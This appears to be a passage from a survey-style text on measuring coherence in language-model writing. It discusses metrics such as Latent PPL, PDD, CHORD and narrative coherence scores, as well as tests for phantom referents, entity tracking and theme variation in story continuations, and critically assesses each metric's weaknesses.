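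On the arXiv papers, removing the section titles raises GPT-2's perplexity by about 1 per cent and its Latent PPL by about 42 per cent. GPT-Neo has better perplexity than GPT-2 but does worse on section order. Deng and colleagues compare the titles to the intermediate steps that a model writes out before answering a hard question. A title states the plan for the next section, which the model can then follow.

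GPT-2 can take in only 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, so by the end of a long section it may no longer have access to the previous one. To check whether this explained the gap, the team repeated the test on Wikipedia articles whose sections all had 500 tokens or fewer. The gap remained. GPT-2's Latent PPL was 5.18 with titles and 6.24 without, compared with 4.78 for the real articles.

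The most common fault was repetition. In GPT-2's Wikipedia-style articles without titles, 7.54 per cent of transitions had a probability below 0.01, and about a quarter of these led to another section of the same type. One article, on a township in Pennsylvania, has two population sections in a row, one from the 2000 census and one from the 2010. Real articles usually go from population to education.

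That article also places the township in Dauphin County in its first section and in Dutchess County in its second. This contradiction is a worse fault than the extra census, but comparing section types cannot detect it.

Increasing model size did not improve Latent PPL. Across four sizes of GPT-2, from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, perplexity on Wikipedia without titles fell from 15.84 to 11.99, while Latent PPL went from 5.47 to 5.58, 5.75 and 5.56.

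### Checking the scores against people

Five graduate students judged articles in the style of PubMed. For each article, they labelled the type of every section and then decided whether the organisation made sense. Each source received between 71 and 128 judgements. The table includes MAUVE, an existing metric that compares two collections of text using a language model's internal activations on them. A higher MAUVE score means the collections are more alike.

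| Source | Perplexity | MAUVE | Latent PPL | Articles judged coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real articles | – | 0.96 | 2.58 | 87% |
| GPT-2 small, with titles | 11.38 | 0.90 | 2.68 | 88% |
| GPT-2 small, without | 11.50 | 0.91 | 3.76 | 71% |
| GPT-Neo, with titles | 10.96 | 0.85 | 4.17 | 66% |
| GPT-Neo, without | 11.09 | 0.75 | 7.92 | 50% |

Latent PPL ranks the four generated sets in the same order as the students do. Perplexity favours GPT-Neo, which the students liked least, and MAUVE does not reflect the large difference that titles make to GPT-2.

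The students' judgements were not independent of the method, however. They first practised on real articles to learn the usual order of sections. Their instructions told them, for example, to call two consecutive "results" sections incoherent if they had never seen this in practice, and to overlook repeated sentences and obviously wrong numbers. So the agreement confirms that Latent PPL measures departures from the usual order, but it is weaker evidence about whether the articles would make sense to an ordinary reader.

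### References to people

For coreference, Deng and colleagues used Wikipedia articles about films, whose plots involve many people. A coreference program finds each person's coreference chain. The researchers then throw away all the other words except the sentence breaks, and replace each name with a gender, which they take from the pronouns that the program has linked to it. From the ferry essay, "Ruth Pell has run the ferry since 2009, and her sister Joan keeps the accounts" would become roughly

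[female 1] [her 1] [unknown 2] [end of sentence]

The program labels Joan "unknown" unless it links a later "she" to that name. The critic estimates the probability of each item from the four items before it.

Real articles had a Latent PPL of 6.26, compared with 6.93 for GPT-Neo and 7.22 for GPT-2 small. GPT-Neo therefore did better on reference despite its worse section order, so a good score on one aspect of discourse is a poor guide to another. Size again made no clear difference among the four GPT-2 models, which scored 7.22, 7.64, 7.27 and 7.62 from smallest to largest.

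Some of the sequences to which the critic assigns low probability are real mistakes, such as "himself" where the sentence needs "him", but others are correct. In a passage about Wayne and Jennifer, the critic gave a correct "him" a very low probability because the four items before it did not mention Wayne. In another, the coreference program linked "his" to a henchwoman, and the procedure labelled her male.

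Some of the difference between real and generated text may also be stylistic. For instance, the models more often repeat a man's name after a pronoun for him in the same sentence, which is unusual but not necessarily confusing. The method would also probably miss the ferry essay's ambiguous "She", because the coreference program would have to choose Ruth or Joan, and either choice would give an ordinary sequence. Tests that check directly whether a continuation refers to the right person avoid some of these problems.

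### Topics

In a topic model, a topic is a set of words that tend to occur together. Deng and colleagues used a model with 100 topics that gives each document a strength for every topic and records which topics tend to appear together. For example, an article with a topic about poets is more likely to include one about publishers than one about football. Because this model has no sequence of states, the researchers report T itself.

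On Wikipedia, T was 124.70 for real articles and 123.30 for those generated by GPT-2 small. For comparison, GPT-2 trained instead on medical papers scored 140.10. On PubMed, T was 174.43 for real papers, 172.70 for GPT-2 and 172.81 for GPT-Neo. The team concludes that these models capture the relations between topics well, and that this is probably easier than getting the order right.

This is a modest achievement, because a topic model of this kind ignores word order, so shuffling every sentence of an article would not change its score. Averages can also hide very bad documents. The two worst of GPT-2's arXiv-style papers repeat a single phrase dozens of times and score 280.88 and 224.74, compared with an average of 161.40.

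The same method can detect quite different faults when it uses a different critic. Deng and colleagues applied a three-topic model to translations from English into German, Spanish or French, and the three topics turned out to match the three languages. A model that chose each word independently often mixed languages within one translation, while a model that generated words one after another rarely did.

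### Why a low score can be a bad sign

Some generated collections score lower than real ones, but this does not mean the generated articles are better organised. On Wikipedia, GPT-2 with titles has a Latent PPL of 4.67, against 4.80 for real articles, and the topic scores follow the same pattern.

Suppose real papers follow the introduction with methods 60 per cent of the time, a case report 30 per cent and results 10 per cent. Real papers then score about 2.45 on this step. A model that always continues with methods scores 1 / 0.6, or about 1.67, although it never writes a case report. A model can therefore get a better (lower) score by always making the most common choice. Deng and colleagues suggest adding a measure of diversity, but leave it for later work.

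A high score is also ambiguous, because an author may have good reasons for an unusual order and the critic can't distinguish a bold structure from a muddled one. The classifier that labels the sections also makes mistakes. It correctly labelled about 89 per cent of PubMed sections and 88 per cent of Wikipedia sections, but only 72.5 per cent of arXiv sections. Because of these mistakes, even real Wikipedia articles sometimes appear to have consecutive "career" sections. Real and generated articles go through the same classifier, so some of the errors should cancel out, unless generated text is harder to label.

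The critic for section order also looks back only one step. An article could go round in circles without ever making an improbable transition.

### Comparing positions instead of transitions

Liu, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Structure Measuring*, look at where in an article each kind of sentence appears. Their metric, Positional Discourse Divergence (PDD), needs a label for the role of every sentence. In news, the roles include the main event, its consequences, earlier events and the journalist's evaluation. A program cuts the generated article and a reference article into N stretches each, finds the mix of roles in every stretch, and averages the differences:

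PDD = (1/N) × Σₙ D(pₙ + ε, qₙ + ε)

D(p, q) = Σᵣ p(r) × log( p(r) / q(r) )

Here pₙ(r) is the share of role r in the n-th stretch of the reference, and qₙ(r) is its share in the generated article. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. The small number ε prevents division by zero.

Suppose two reports on the ferry's closure have eight sentences each, four on the closure and four on its background. The reference has three closure sentences in its first half and one in its second, while the generated report has one in its first half and three in its second. With N = 2 and ignoring ε, each half contributes 0.75 × log 3 + 0.25 × log(1/3), so PDD is about 0.55. With N = 1 the two reports have the same mix and PDD is zero. With N = 8 the metric compares them sentence by sentence, which penalizes small changes in order that readers would not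 mind. The right N depends on the genre, and the evaluator has to choose it.

The team's earlier paper, *Instruct-SCTG* (2023), explains that the positional measure uses stretches because generated texts rarely have the same number of sentences as the reference. It also found that this measure generally correlated better with people's coherence ratings than exact matching did.

To validate PDD, Liu, Su and colleagues made two scrambled versions of each article, one with all the sentences shuffled and one with sentences shuffled only within stretches of the text. For each kind of text, crowd workers chose the more coherent version in each of 50 pairs, and the team computed kappa between the metric's rankings and the majority's choices.

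| Kappa with people | News | Answers to open questions | Recipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matching of roles | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| BLEU | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| BERTScore | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| PDD | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.66 |

BERTScore compares the meanings of words and ignores discourse roles, yet it does about as well as PDD. Liu, Su and colleagues explain that both versions come from the same article, so a metric that compares wording can easily identify which is closer to the original. That advantage would disappear with two articles on different events. But the test also favours PDD, because one of the two versions changes the order only within stretches, which is the kind of change PDD is designed to tolerate. No language model wrote any of the texts, so the test doesn't show how well PDD tracks coherence in generated articles. To score those, PDD needs a program to label the sentences,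 and the team's program was right on only 67 per cent of news sentences.

### Comparing collections without choosing an aspect

Latent PPL and PDD both require researchers to decide in advance what to look for. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation*, leave that decision to a large language model. In their metric, CHORD, the open model Qwen3.5-27B reads each passage inside a prompt that asks for its meaning in one word, considering its coherence and the ordering of its ideas. The researchers ignore the word and keep a list of numbers, the model's internal activations at the end of the prompt. They then compare the lists from generated and human passages:

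distance = average similarity among generated passages + average similarity among human passages − 2 × average similarity between the two groups

The similarity of two lists a and b is exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²), which is 1 for identical lists and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. The constant σ sets how quickly it falls.

The team took 500 human passages of 100 to 400 words and damaged them in nine ways. A language model inserted the errors of meaning, such as contradictions, and wrote harmless paraphrases as a control. The table shows how much three metrics change, in standard deviations across samples of human text. A useful metric should change much more for the damaged passages than for the paraphrases.

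| Change to the passages | Perplexity | MAUVE, with GPT-2 | CHORD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless paraphrase | 1.4 | 27.3 | 6.0 |
| Contradictions | 1.1 | 27.6 | 84.3 |
| Reversed causes and effects | 0.8 | 23.1 | 25.6 |
| Drift between topics | 1.8 | 18.9 | 79.7 |
| Shuffled sentences | 7.4 | 24.5 | 358 |

Perplexity changes no more for contradictions than for paraphrases, and MAUVE changes about equally for both. CHORD separates all nine kinds of damage from the control, but with some smaller models in place of Qwen3.5-27B, it misses the subtler kinds, such as reversed causes.

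Liu, Zhu and colleagues also gave several models the first 128 tokens of a human text and had them write the next 128. Measured by CHORD, human continuations were closest to the reference texts, followed by those of models that write one token at a time, and then those of diffusion models, which refine a whole passage at once. In a separate check on eight GPT-2 settings, CHORD's ranking correlated at 0.98 with people's judgements of which output makes sense. These are small models, though, and 128 tokens is less than a page. Unlike Latent PPL, CHORD doesn't indicate which transition or referent went wrong.

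### What changes with larger models

Deng and colleagues warned that their largest model had only 1.5 billion parameters and that some abilities appear only in much larger models. Later evidence suggests that recent models, unlike earlier ones, follow the usual section order more faithfully than people do.

Sadallah and colleagues' 2026 comparison of linguistics introductions comes closest to repeating the section-order test. The 76 human introductions contain 36 different sequences of the three standard moves (field, gap, new study). Given a basic prompt, Claude Opus 4.8 produced 24 sequences for the same papers and GPT-5.5 produced 18. Of the human introductions, 46 per cent opened by asserting the importance of the topic, compared with 58 to 84 per cent of the models' introductions. About a third of the human introductions went straight to earlier research, which the models almost never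 did.

When the prompt also described the moves and said that they could come in any order, the number of sequences fell from 18 to 9 for GPT-5.5 and from 24 to 11 for Claude. The description made these models less like human writers, whereas section titles had brought GPT-2 closer to human articles. GPT-5.5 also labelled the moves, which might have biased the comparison, although it was about as accurate as trained people (90 against 91 per cent). Outlines this regular would probably get a very good Latent PPL when measured against human introductions.

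In the newspaper debate essays that Kim and colleagues studied, one supporting paragraph followed another in 50.5 per cent of human transitions and 36.0 per cent of model transitions. The models moved on to a proposal sooner. *StoryScope* (2026) found that AI-written stories have tighter thematic unity, fewer loose ends, and fewer flashbacks and jumps in time than human ones. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (Hadad, Loru and colleagues, 2026) found much the same networks of people and relations in both encyclopedias' articles, but the test is weak because Grokipedia largely copies or rewrites Wikipedia.

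Reference may be harder for large models than section order. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) describes an experiment in which Ilinykh and colleagues compared 60 human stories about sequences of film images with stories by five models, including Claude 4.5 and GPT-4o. They measured how continuously a story refers to the same people, how long its characters persist, how its topics change, how varied the unstated links between sentences are, and how closely its characters match the images. The human stories scored higher on every measure except the match with the images. The five measures averaged 0.50 for the human stories and 0.32 to 0.45 for the models' stories.

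These measures assume that more continuity is better, which is debatable for stories with many characters. But the human stories were also much less predictable, with a perplexity of 13.58 under one of the models, Qwen3-VL, against 3.12 to 4.31 for the machine-written stories. Ranking the stories by perplexity would have put the human ones last.

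## Tests of whether a continuation keeps track of people and things

Researchers can test reference more directly than Latent PPL does by giving a model a text that allows only certain referents and checking which ones it goes on to use. Some of these tests use sentence pairs and others use whole stories.

### Things that do not exist

A phantom referent is a thing that a text mentions as if it existed, although an earlier sentence has denied that it exists or left this in doubt. For example, "It follows him everywhere" makes sense after "Arthur owns a dog", but not after "Arthur doesn't own a dog", which introduces no dog for "it" to refer to.

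Schuster and Linzen (2022), in *When a sentence does not introduce a discourse entity*, used four kinds of paired contexts to test whether four sizes of GPT-2 and the largest GPT-3 model refer to entities that the context never introduced.

| Introduces a cake | Does not introduce a cake |
|---|---|
| Michael baked a cake | Michael didn't bake a cake |
| Michael baked a cake | Michael wants to bake a cake |
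| I know that Michael baked a cake | I doubt that Michael baked a cake |
| Michael managed to bake a cake | Michael failed to bake a cake |

After each context they measured the probability of two continuations. One refers to the cake ("It was the best thing at the picnic"), and the other is a control that fits either context ("It's not a big deal"). The score is the first continuation's share of the two:

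relative probability = P(R | C) / ( P(R | C) + P(N | C) )

C is the context, R is the continuation about the cake, and N is the control. A model passes an item if this share is higher after the context that introduces a cake.

The control matters because a model may spread its probability over many more continuations in one context than in the other. Suppose R has probability 0.0002 after "Michael baked a cake" and 0.0003 after "Michael didn't bake a cake". From these figures alone, the model seems to have missed the negation. But if N has probability 0.00005 in the first context and 0.0009 in the second, R's share of their combined probability is 0.80 in the first and 0.25 in the second, so the model passes.

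The models passed almost all items for three of the four kinds of pair. They performed at chance on the fourth, "know" and "doubt", but people were also less consistent on those items. After "I doubt that Carla got a pet rat", many participants chose "It is very noisy at night", apparently because they read the noise as a reason for the doubt.

A model could also have succeeded by learning that negated sentences often precede phrases like "it's not a big deal", without representing that there is no cake. Schuster and Linzen therefore ran a second experiment with two nouns in each context, such as "John owns a dog but he doesn't own a cat", and compared "The dog follows him wherever he goes" with "The cat follows him wherever he goes". They also swapped the nouns and the order of the clauses, giving four versions of each context.

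People were right on almost every item. GPT-3 was above chance on every kind of pair, but got all four versions right for only slightly more than half of the items. The smallest GPT-2 favoured the same continuation in all four versions of 52.3 per cent of items, regardless of which animal existed, while GPT-3 did so for 7 per cent.

A model might rarely produce either of the sentences in such a test, so the researchers also let GPT-2 XL and GPT-3 write their own continuations of the two-noun contexts, requiring only that each begin with "the". A linguistics student who did not know the study's purpose marked which nouns each continuation referred back to.

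| Model | Refers back to the thing that exists | Refers back to a phantom |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 43.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-3 | 52.3% | 21.1% |

In one example from GPT-3, Chris managed to knit a hat but failed to knit a bag, and the continuation is "The bag is not stuffed."

These rates probably overstate how often phantoms appear in ordinary text, because every prompt mentioned a missing thing and the opening "the" encouraged a reference back. The labels also depend on one reader's judgement. For example, "The cat that he liked had been adopted by someone else" makes sense after John fails to get a cat, because it describes a different cat.

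### What larger models miss

*LIEDER* (Zhu and Frank, 2024) extended the test to Llama 2 and Llama 3, with up to 70 billion parameters, and to two OpenAI models, babbage-002 and davinci-002. All of them always or almost always gave "The dog is very cute" a higher probability when the context contained one dog than when it contained none. They did worse when there were two dogs. After "John owns a dog and Mark owns a dog too", the phrase "the dog" could mean either animal, but the models often gave the sentence as much probability as when there was only one dog.

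Zhu and Frank attribute this to the models' failure to treat the second "a dog" as a new dog, because the models did better when the text made the difference between the dogs explicit. The ferry essay has the same fault where "She" follows a sentence about two sisters.

Even correct choices can depend on individual words. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Meaning Beyond Truth Conditions*, tested four Llama 3 models of up to 8 billion parameters and the same two OpenAI models. All six gave a sentence about a cow a higher probability after "The farmer owned a cow" than after "The farmer didn't own a cow". When the researchers began that sentence with "In fact", all six reversed their preference, while people's choices stayed the same. The researchers suggest this happens because "in fact" tends to occur near negation.

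Both studies needed the probability of every word, which OpenAI did not provide for its newer models. *Correct-Detect* (2025) instead asked models which noun a pronoun referred to, with the option of calling it ambiguous. When the pronoun was ambiguous, the consistency of GPT-4o's answers fell from 43.46 to 40.40 per cent, and that of Llama 3.1's from 25.66 to 23.59 per cent. The consistency of people's answers fell about four times as much. A model that barely reacts to ambiguity when reading may also fail to avoid it when writing, although the study did not test this.

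Following objects from place to place is much easier for large models. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, wrote short stories in which people carry objects between rooms, then asked where one object ended up. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, both with about 70 billion parameters, were almost always right, even with four objects and four places. People's accuracy fell from 87.2 per cent with one stationary object to 65.0 per cent with three moving ones. However, people had 40 seconds to read the story and 15 to answer, while a model can use the full text as it answers.

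Drożdż and Heilbron also compared base models from the OLMo 2 family with versions trained to follow instructions. The training raised accuracy on open questions by up to 52.4 percentage points. It did not help when the researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to the right and wrong places, and for the smallest model accuracy fell from 88.5 to 78.0 per cent. This suggests that post-training mainly helps a model report what the base model already tracks. The stories are short and the models only read them, so the result does not show that a model will keep track of its own characters over many pages.

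### Protagonists who disappear

Papalampidi, Cao and Kočiský (2022), in *Towards Coherent and Consistent Use of Entities in Narrative Generation*, looked at whole stories. They noticed that models tend to drop the first protagonists after a while and bring in unrelated characters. To measure this, a program finds the coreference chains, takes the three characters with the most mentions as the protagonists, and cuts the story into L equal sections. Each protagonist's span is

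Cᵢ = (last section that mentions i) − (first section that mentions i)

Suppose L = 10 and a story about the ferry has these protagonists:

| Protagonist | Sections with a mention | Span |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 1, 2, 3, 6, 10 | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| Joan | 1, 2, 3 | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| The consultant | 4, 5 | 5 − 4 = 1 |

The story's average span is 4, out of a possible 9. If Joan came back in section 9, her span would rise to 8 and the average to 6. The measure ignores gaps, so a protagonist who appears only in the first and last sections gets the maximum.

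The researchers trained a model of about 300 million parameters on Wikipedia plot summaries, then had it write 1,000-token stories from lists of people and things in real summaries. Like a prefix, a list requires the story to keep using certain characters. They also built two versions of the model with an added memory that has a slot for each item on the list. The slots stay fixed in one version and change as the story proceeds in the other.

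| Source | Perplexity on real summaries | Different people and things per story | Average span | Attribute uniqueness | Uniqueness adjusted for span |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human summaries | – | 10.26 | 5.65 | 86.70 | 48.99 |
| Plain model | 16.06 | 19.74 | 3.29 | 71.24 | 23.44 |
| Fixed memory | 16.25 | 17.47 | 5.18 | 63.66 | 32.97 |
| Changing memory | 15.97 | 17.22 | 5.16 | 64.86 | 33.47 |

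The plain model used nearly twice as many people and things as the human summaries but mentioned each less than half as often (4.84 times, compared with 10.70). One of its stories begins with Daffy Duck and Egghead and later turns to a Mayor Bill Breen and a construction project. Adding the memory brought the span close to the human figure but hardly changed perplexity.

The plain model did much better on stories from Reddit, with a span of 5.22 compared with 5.71 for human writers. Many characters in these stories are "I" or "the soldier" rather than named people. The model used fewer different people and things than the human writers in this genre, so its tendency to introduce new ones depends on the genre.

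The models also got worse at predicting mentions of people and things in later sections of real stories, even though they could still access the list.

Attribute uniqueness is meant to capture whether each character has a distinct identity. The attributes of a character are all the verbs and adjectives in the sentences that mention it. If Aᵢ is that set, and Bᵢ is the set of verbs and adjectives in all the other sentences, then

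Vᵢ = (number of words in Aᵢ that are not in Bᵢ) / (number of words in Aᵢ)

In the story "Ruth steered the old boat. Ruth repaired the engine. Joan paid an old bill", Ruth's attributes are "steered", "old" and "repaired". Her score is 2/3 because "old" also appears in the sentence about Joan.

A character who appears only once can easily score well, so the researchers multiply the average of V by C / L, where C is the story's average span. The plain model beats both memory versions on V alone but loses to both after this adjustment, so its low adjusted score comes from its short span.

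The researchers' name for this measure, "consistency", is also misleading. If one sentence calls Ruth an only child and another gives her a sister, V does not detect the conflict, because the verbs and adjectives may still be unique to her.

Two judges rated each of 494 stories on several questions. The span correlated at 0.32 with their coherence ratings, and V at only 0.08 with their consistency ratings. The 0.32 is modest, given that the coherence question asked whether the protagonists appear throughout the story, which is almost what the span measures. Noise in the ratings may be part of the reason, since the two judges gave the same coherence rating only 59.5 per cent of the time.

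A story with a good span can still be hard to read. In one story from the fixed-memory model, Daffy "tells Daffy about his feelings for Daffy".

### Human and model stories about the same pictures

Newer studies compare reference in stories by humans and by much larger models. *Coreference as an indicator of context scope in multimodal narrative* (Ilinykh, Lappin and colleagues, 2025) used 3,786 sequences of film images, each with a human-written story. Seven models that accept images, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, wrote stories for the same sequences. A coreference program then found the characters in every sentence.

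For example, the two sentences in "Ruth and Joan opened the office. Ruth phoned the consultant." share one character, Ruth. Half of the first sentence's characters (Joan) disappear, and half of the second's (the consultant) are new. The table gives averages over all pairs of neighbouring sentences.

| Measure | Human stories | Seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that share a character | 0.23 | 0.03–0.15 |
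| Share of characters dropped | 0.67 | 0.77–0.91 |
| Share of characters that are new | 0.63 | 0.74–0.88 |
| Pairs with a complete change of characters | 0.27 | 0.37–0.57 |

The models' stories switch characters more, but they are also longer. GPT-4o's stories averaged 213 words, compared with 85 for people's. Much of the extra text sets the mood, as in "The atmosphere was lively", and a sentence with no characters counts as dropping everyone in the previous sentence. The last row is better evidence because it includes only pairs in which both sentences have characters, and the gap remains.

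Some of the output was barely a story. DeepSeek-VL2's smaller version sometimes described the images instead, and Gemini once wrote a single sentence.

In the experiment that Lappin describes, Ilinykh, Jang and colleagues (2026, *Humans vs Vision-Language Models*) compared newer models with people on 60 image sequences. They split each story into one segment per image and calculated their five measures as follows.

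| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Coreference | average length of a coreference chain / number of chains |
| Discourse relations | number of different relation types / number of links between neighbouring segments |
| Topic change | number of changes of topic / (number of segments − 1) |
| Character persistence | continuity / spread |
| Character grounding | match between characters in the text and in the images / overall match between the text and the images |

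Continuity is the share of pairs of neighbouring segments in which both mention a character, and spread is the distance between the character's first and last segments as a share of the maximum. Some of the ratios can exceed 1, so the researchers apply tanh to each, which maps positive numbers into the range from 0 to 1. For example, a story with three chains that average five mentions has a coreference ratio of 5/3, which becomes 0.93.

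The Narrative Coherence Score (NCS) is either the ordinary average of the five results or their geometric mean. The geometric mean, the fifth root of their product, drops sharply if any one result is close to zero. The table gives the results for a short prompt that asked for a story fitting the images.

| Source | Coreference | Relations | Topic change | Persistence | Grounding | NCS, average | NCS, geometric |
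|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| InternVL3 | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.06 |

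The human average is significantly higher than every model's, although several of the gaps are small. About 14 per cent of the links between segments in human stories are causal, compared with less than 2 per cent in any model's stories, which mostly present events in sequence. Llama 4 Scout's low persistence score may come partly from the scoring method, because a story gets zero if the program cannot match its characters to the names supplied with the images.

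A longer prompt asked for a story worth telling that was coherent across the images and referred to characters consistently. The researchers paid people to write new stories under the same instructions. They dropped six of the 60 sequences because a classifier flagged some of the human stories as possibly written by a model. On the remaining 54, the human average fell from 0.50 to 0.48. GPT-4o rose from 0.45 to 0.46 and Llama 4 Scout from 0.32 to 0.38, while the other three models fell slightly. Only Llama 4 Scout moved significantly closer to the human score.

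With the longer prompt, the average human story grew from 76 to 165 words, close to the length of the models' stories, and the human coreference score fell from 0.79 to 0.69, compared with 0.66 for GPT-4o. Part of the original gap in coreference may therefore have been due to the difference in length.

### Faults and habits

A higher NCS does not always mean a more coherent story. Suppose Ruth appears in the first three of a story's five segments. Her continuity and spread are both 2/4, so her persistence, the ratio of the two, is 1. If she also returns in the last segment, her continuity stays at 2/4, but her spread rises to 4/4 and her persistence falls to 0.5. The measure that Papalampidi and colleagues use would instead give the story a higher score for her return.

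Topic change has a similar problem. If each of the ferry essay's six paragraphs counts as a segment, with the topics ferry, ferry, ferry, birds, cameras and ferry, the topic changes in three of the five steps. The score is 0.6, or 0.54 after tanh, higher than the human average of 0.43. The drift that makes the essay incoherent would therefore improve its score.

The researchers claim only that people and models organise stories differently, not that people should win on every measure. Lappin, who worked on both picture studies, goes further, suggesting that the results may support the intuition that human writing reflects a deeper pattern of understanding. That would need evidence from readers, and neither study asked readers to judge the stories. Causal links may well make a story better, but a story can be clear without them.

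A difference from human writing is more likely to be an error if it makes a reader lose track of someone or something. Phantom referents and an ambiguous "she" usually do this. A protagonist's disappearance from a plot summary probably does too, although a novelist may abandon a character on purpose.

Other differences are matters of style. Beyer, Loáiciga and Schlangen (2021), in *Is Incoherence Surprising?*, compared sentences such as "you can't see him yet" with versions that replace "him" with the full phrase, "the man at the top of the ladder". The repetition is clumsy, but it is still clear who is meant. GPT-2 favoured the pronoun in only 42 to 56 per cent of cases, depending on the genre.

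The stories in these tests are at most a few pages long. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that models sometimes contradict facts about their own characters in longer stories. Length alone does not predict how often this happens. *ConWriter* (2026) reports that strong models still drift in long stories, but that some make fewer consistency errors relative to length when the story is four times as long.

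## Themes in continuations of published short stories

A story can be clear about who is who and still drift from its subject. In *Narrative Flattening* (May 2026), Li and colleagues had language models finish published short stories that had been cut off part-way, then compared how the models and the original writers moved from one subject to the next.

### One story, two endings

The stories are all in English and come from three collections.

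| Collection | Stories | Origin | Median length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| The New Yorker | 3,023 | Fiction that the magazine published between 1945 and 2019, under 5,000 words | 2,695 |
| Tell Me a Story | 230 | 28 recruited writers who responded to prompts in workshops | 1,405 |
| StoryStar | 100 | A free website where anyone can publish | 2,478 |

The researchers cut each story after 40, 60, 80 and 90 per cent of its sentences and compared the models' continuations of each prefix with the author's own ending. Because both continue the same story from the same point, they cannot differ merely because one belongs to a different story. Latent PPL lacks this control because it compares unmatched collections.

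The continuations come from four versions of a 32-billion-parameter model in the OLMo family of open models. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the family's third generation. The first version is the base model, and each later version adds one stage of post-training to the one before. The stages are, in order, supervised fine-tuning (SFT); direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers; and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems.

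Each version generated five continuations of every prefix, or about 268,000 in all. The base model received only the prefix. The other three also received an instruction to finish the story in the same style and voice, in about as many words as the author had used.

### Measuring movement between subjects

Like the early formula for local coherence, the theme measure starts by turning each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, known as a sentence embedding. Li and colleagues used an OpenAI embedding model that produces 3,072 numbers per sentence. Each sentence is then a point in space, and a story is a path through these points. The jump between two neighbouring sentences is the distance between their points:

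jumpₜ = √( Σₖ (zₜ,ₖ − zₜ₋₁,ₖ)² )

Here zₜ,ₖ is the k-th number in the embedding of sentence t. The researchers scale every embedding to length 1, so a jump is 0 when two embeddings are identical and never exceeds 2. The jump equals √(2 − 2 cos), where cos is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, so a larger jump means the sentences are less similar.

The theme measure is the coefficient of variation (CV) of the jumps within one continuation:

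CV = (standard deviation of the jumps) / (mean of the jumps)

Suppose a continuation has five sentences, four about the Wenmouth ferry and a last one about Ruth Pell's childhood, and the four jumps between them are 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 1.6. The mean jump is 1.0. The differences from the mean are −0.2, −0.2, −0.2 and 0.6, and their squares average 0.12. The standard deviation is √0.12, so the CV is about 0.35. The CV would be 0 if all four jumps were the same size, and it is higher when a text stays on one subject and then moves abruptly to another.

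The early formula uses the average similarity instead of the spread. Foltz (1996), in *Latent semantic analysis for text-based research*, measured it in four versions of a text on heart disease that other researchers had varied in coherence. The average similarity of neighbouring sentences was 0.177 for the least coherent version and 0.242 for the most coherent, and readers understood the versions with higher averages better. Four versions of one text are weak evidence, but the average does respond to how far apart neighbouring sentences are, whereas the CV stays the same if every jump doubles.

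### What post-training changed

The table gives the average CV over all four cut points.

| Collection | Authors | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The New Yorker | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Tell Me a Story | 0.098 | 0.098 | 0.080 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| StoryStar | 0.110 | 0.113 | 0.095 | 0.085 | 0.085 |

On the New Yorker stories, the base model's CV is 8 per cent below the authors', and the gap grows to 15 per cent after supervised fine-tuning and 22 per cent after preference optimisation. The last stage makes no difference. On the other two collections, the base model's CV is about the same as the authors', and most of the drop comes with supervised fine-tuning.

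Nine in ten of the New Yorker authors' endings have a CV between 0.063 and 0.162, compared with 0.056 to 0.108 for the RLVR model. Both write even-paced endings, but the model rarely writes very uneven ones, a difference the averages don't show.

Post-training did not make the jumps smaller. The RLVR model's average jump was 1.167, slightly more than the authors' 1.133, while the standard deviation fell from 0.117 to 0.095. These averages correspond to similarities of about 0.32 and 0.36, respectively. By Foltz's measure, the post-trained endings are slightly less locally coherent, although Li and colleagues describe them as more so.

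The results for theme do not clearly support their further conclusion that post-training compresses professional fiction the most. The gap between authors and the RLVR model is 0.025 for StoryStar, 0.023 for The New Yorker and 0.017 for Tell Me a Story. StoryStar, which has no editors, has the highest human CV, so uneven movement is not in itself a sign of skill.

The position of the cut matters most for the base model, as the New Yorker figures show.

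| Prefix | Authors | Base | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.107 | 0.106 | 0.098 | 0.082 |
| 60% | 0.105 | 0.103 | 0.094 | 0.083 |
| 80% | 0.103 | 0.086 | 0.084 | 0.081 |
| 90% | 0.100 | 0.075 | 0.078 | 0.078 |

RLVR's scores are within 0.001 of DPO's at every cut. The base model matches the authors when most of a story is still to be written, but it scores lower than every post-trained version when only a tenth is left. The steady fall in scores from one training stage to the next therefore does not hold near the end of a story.

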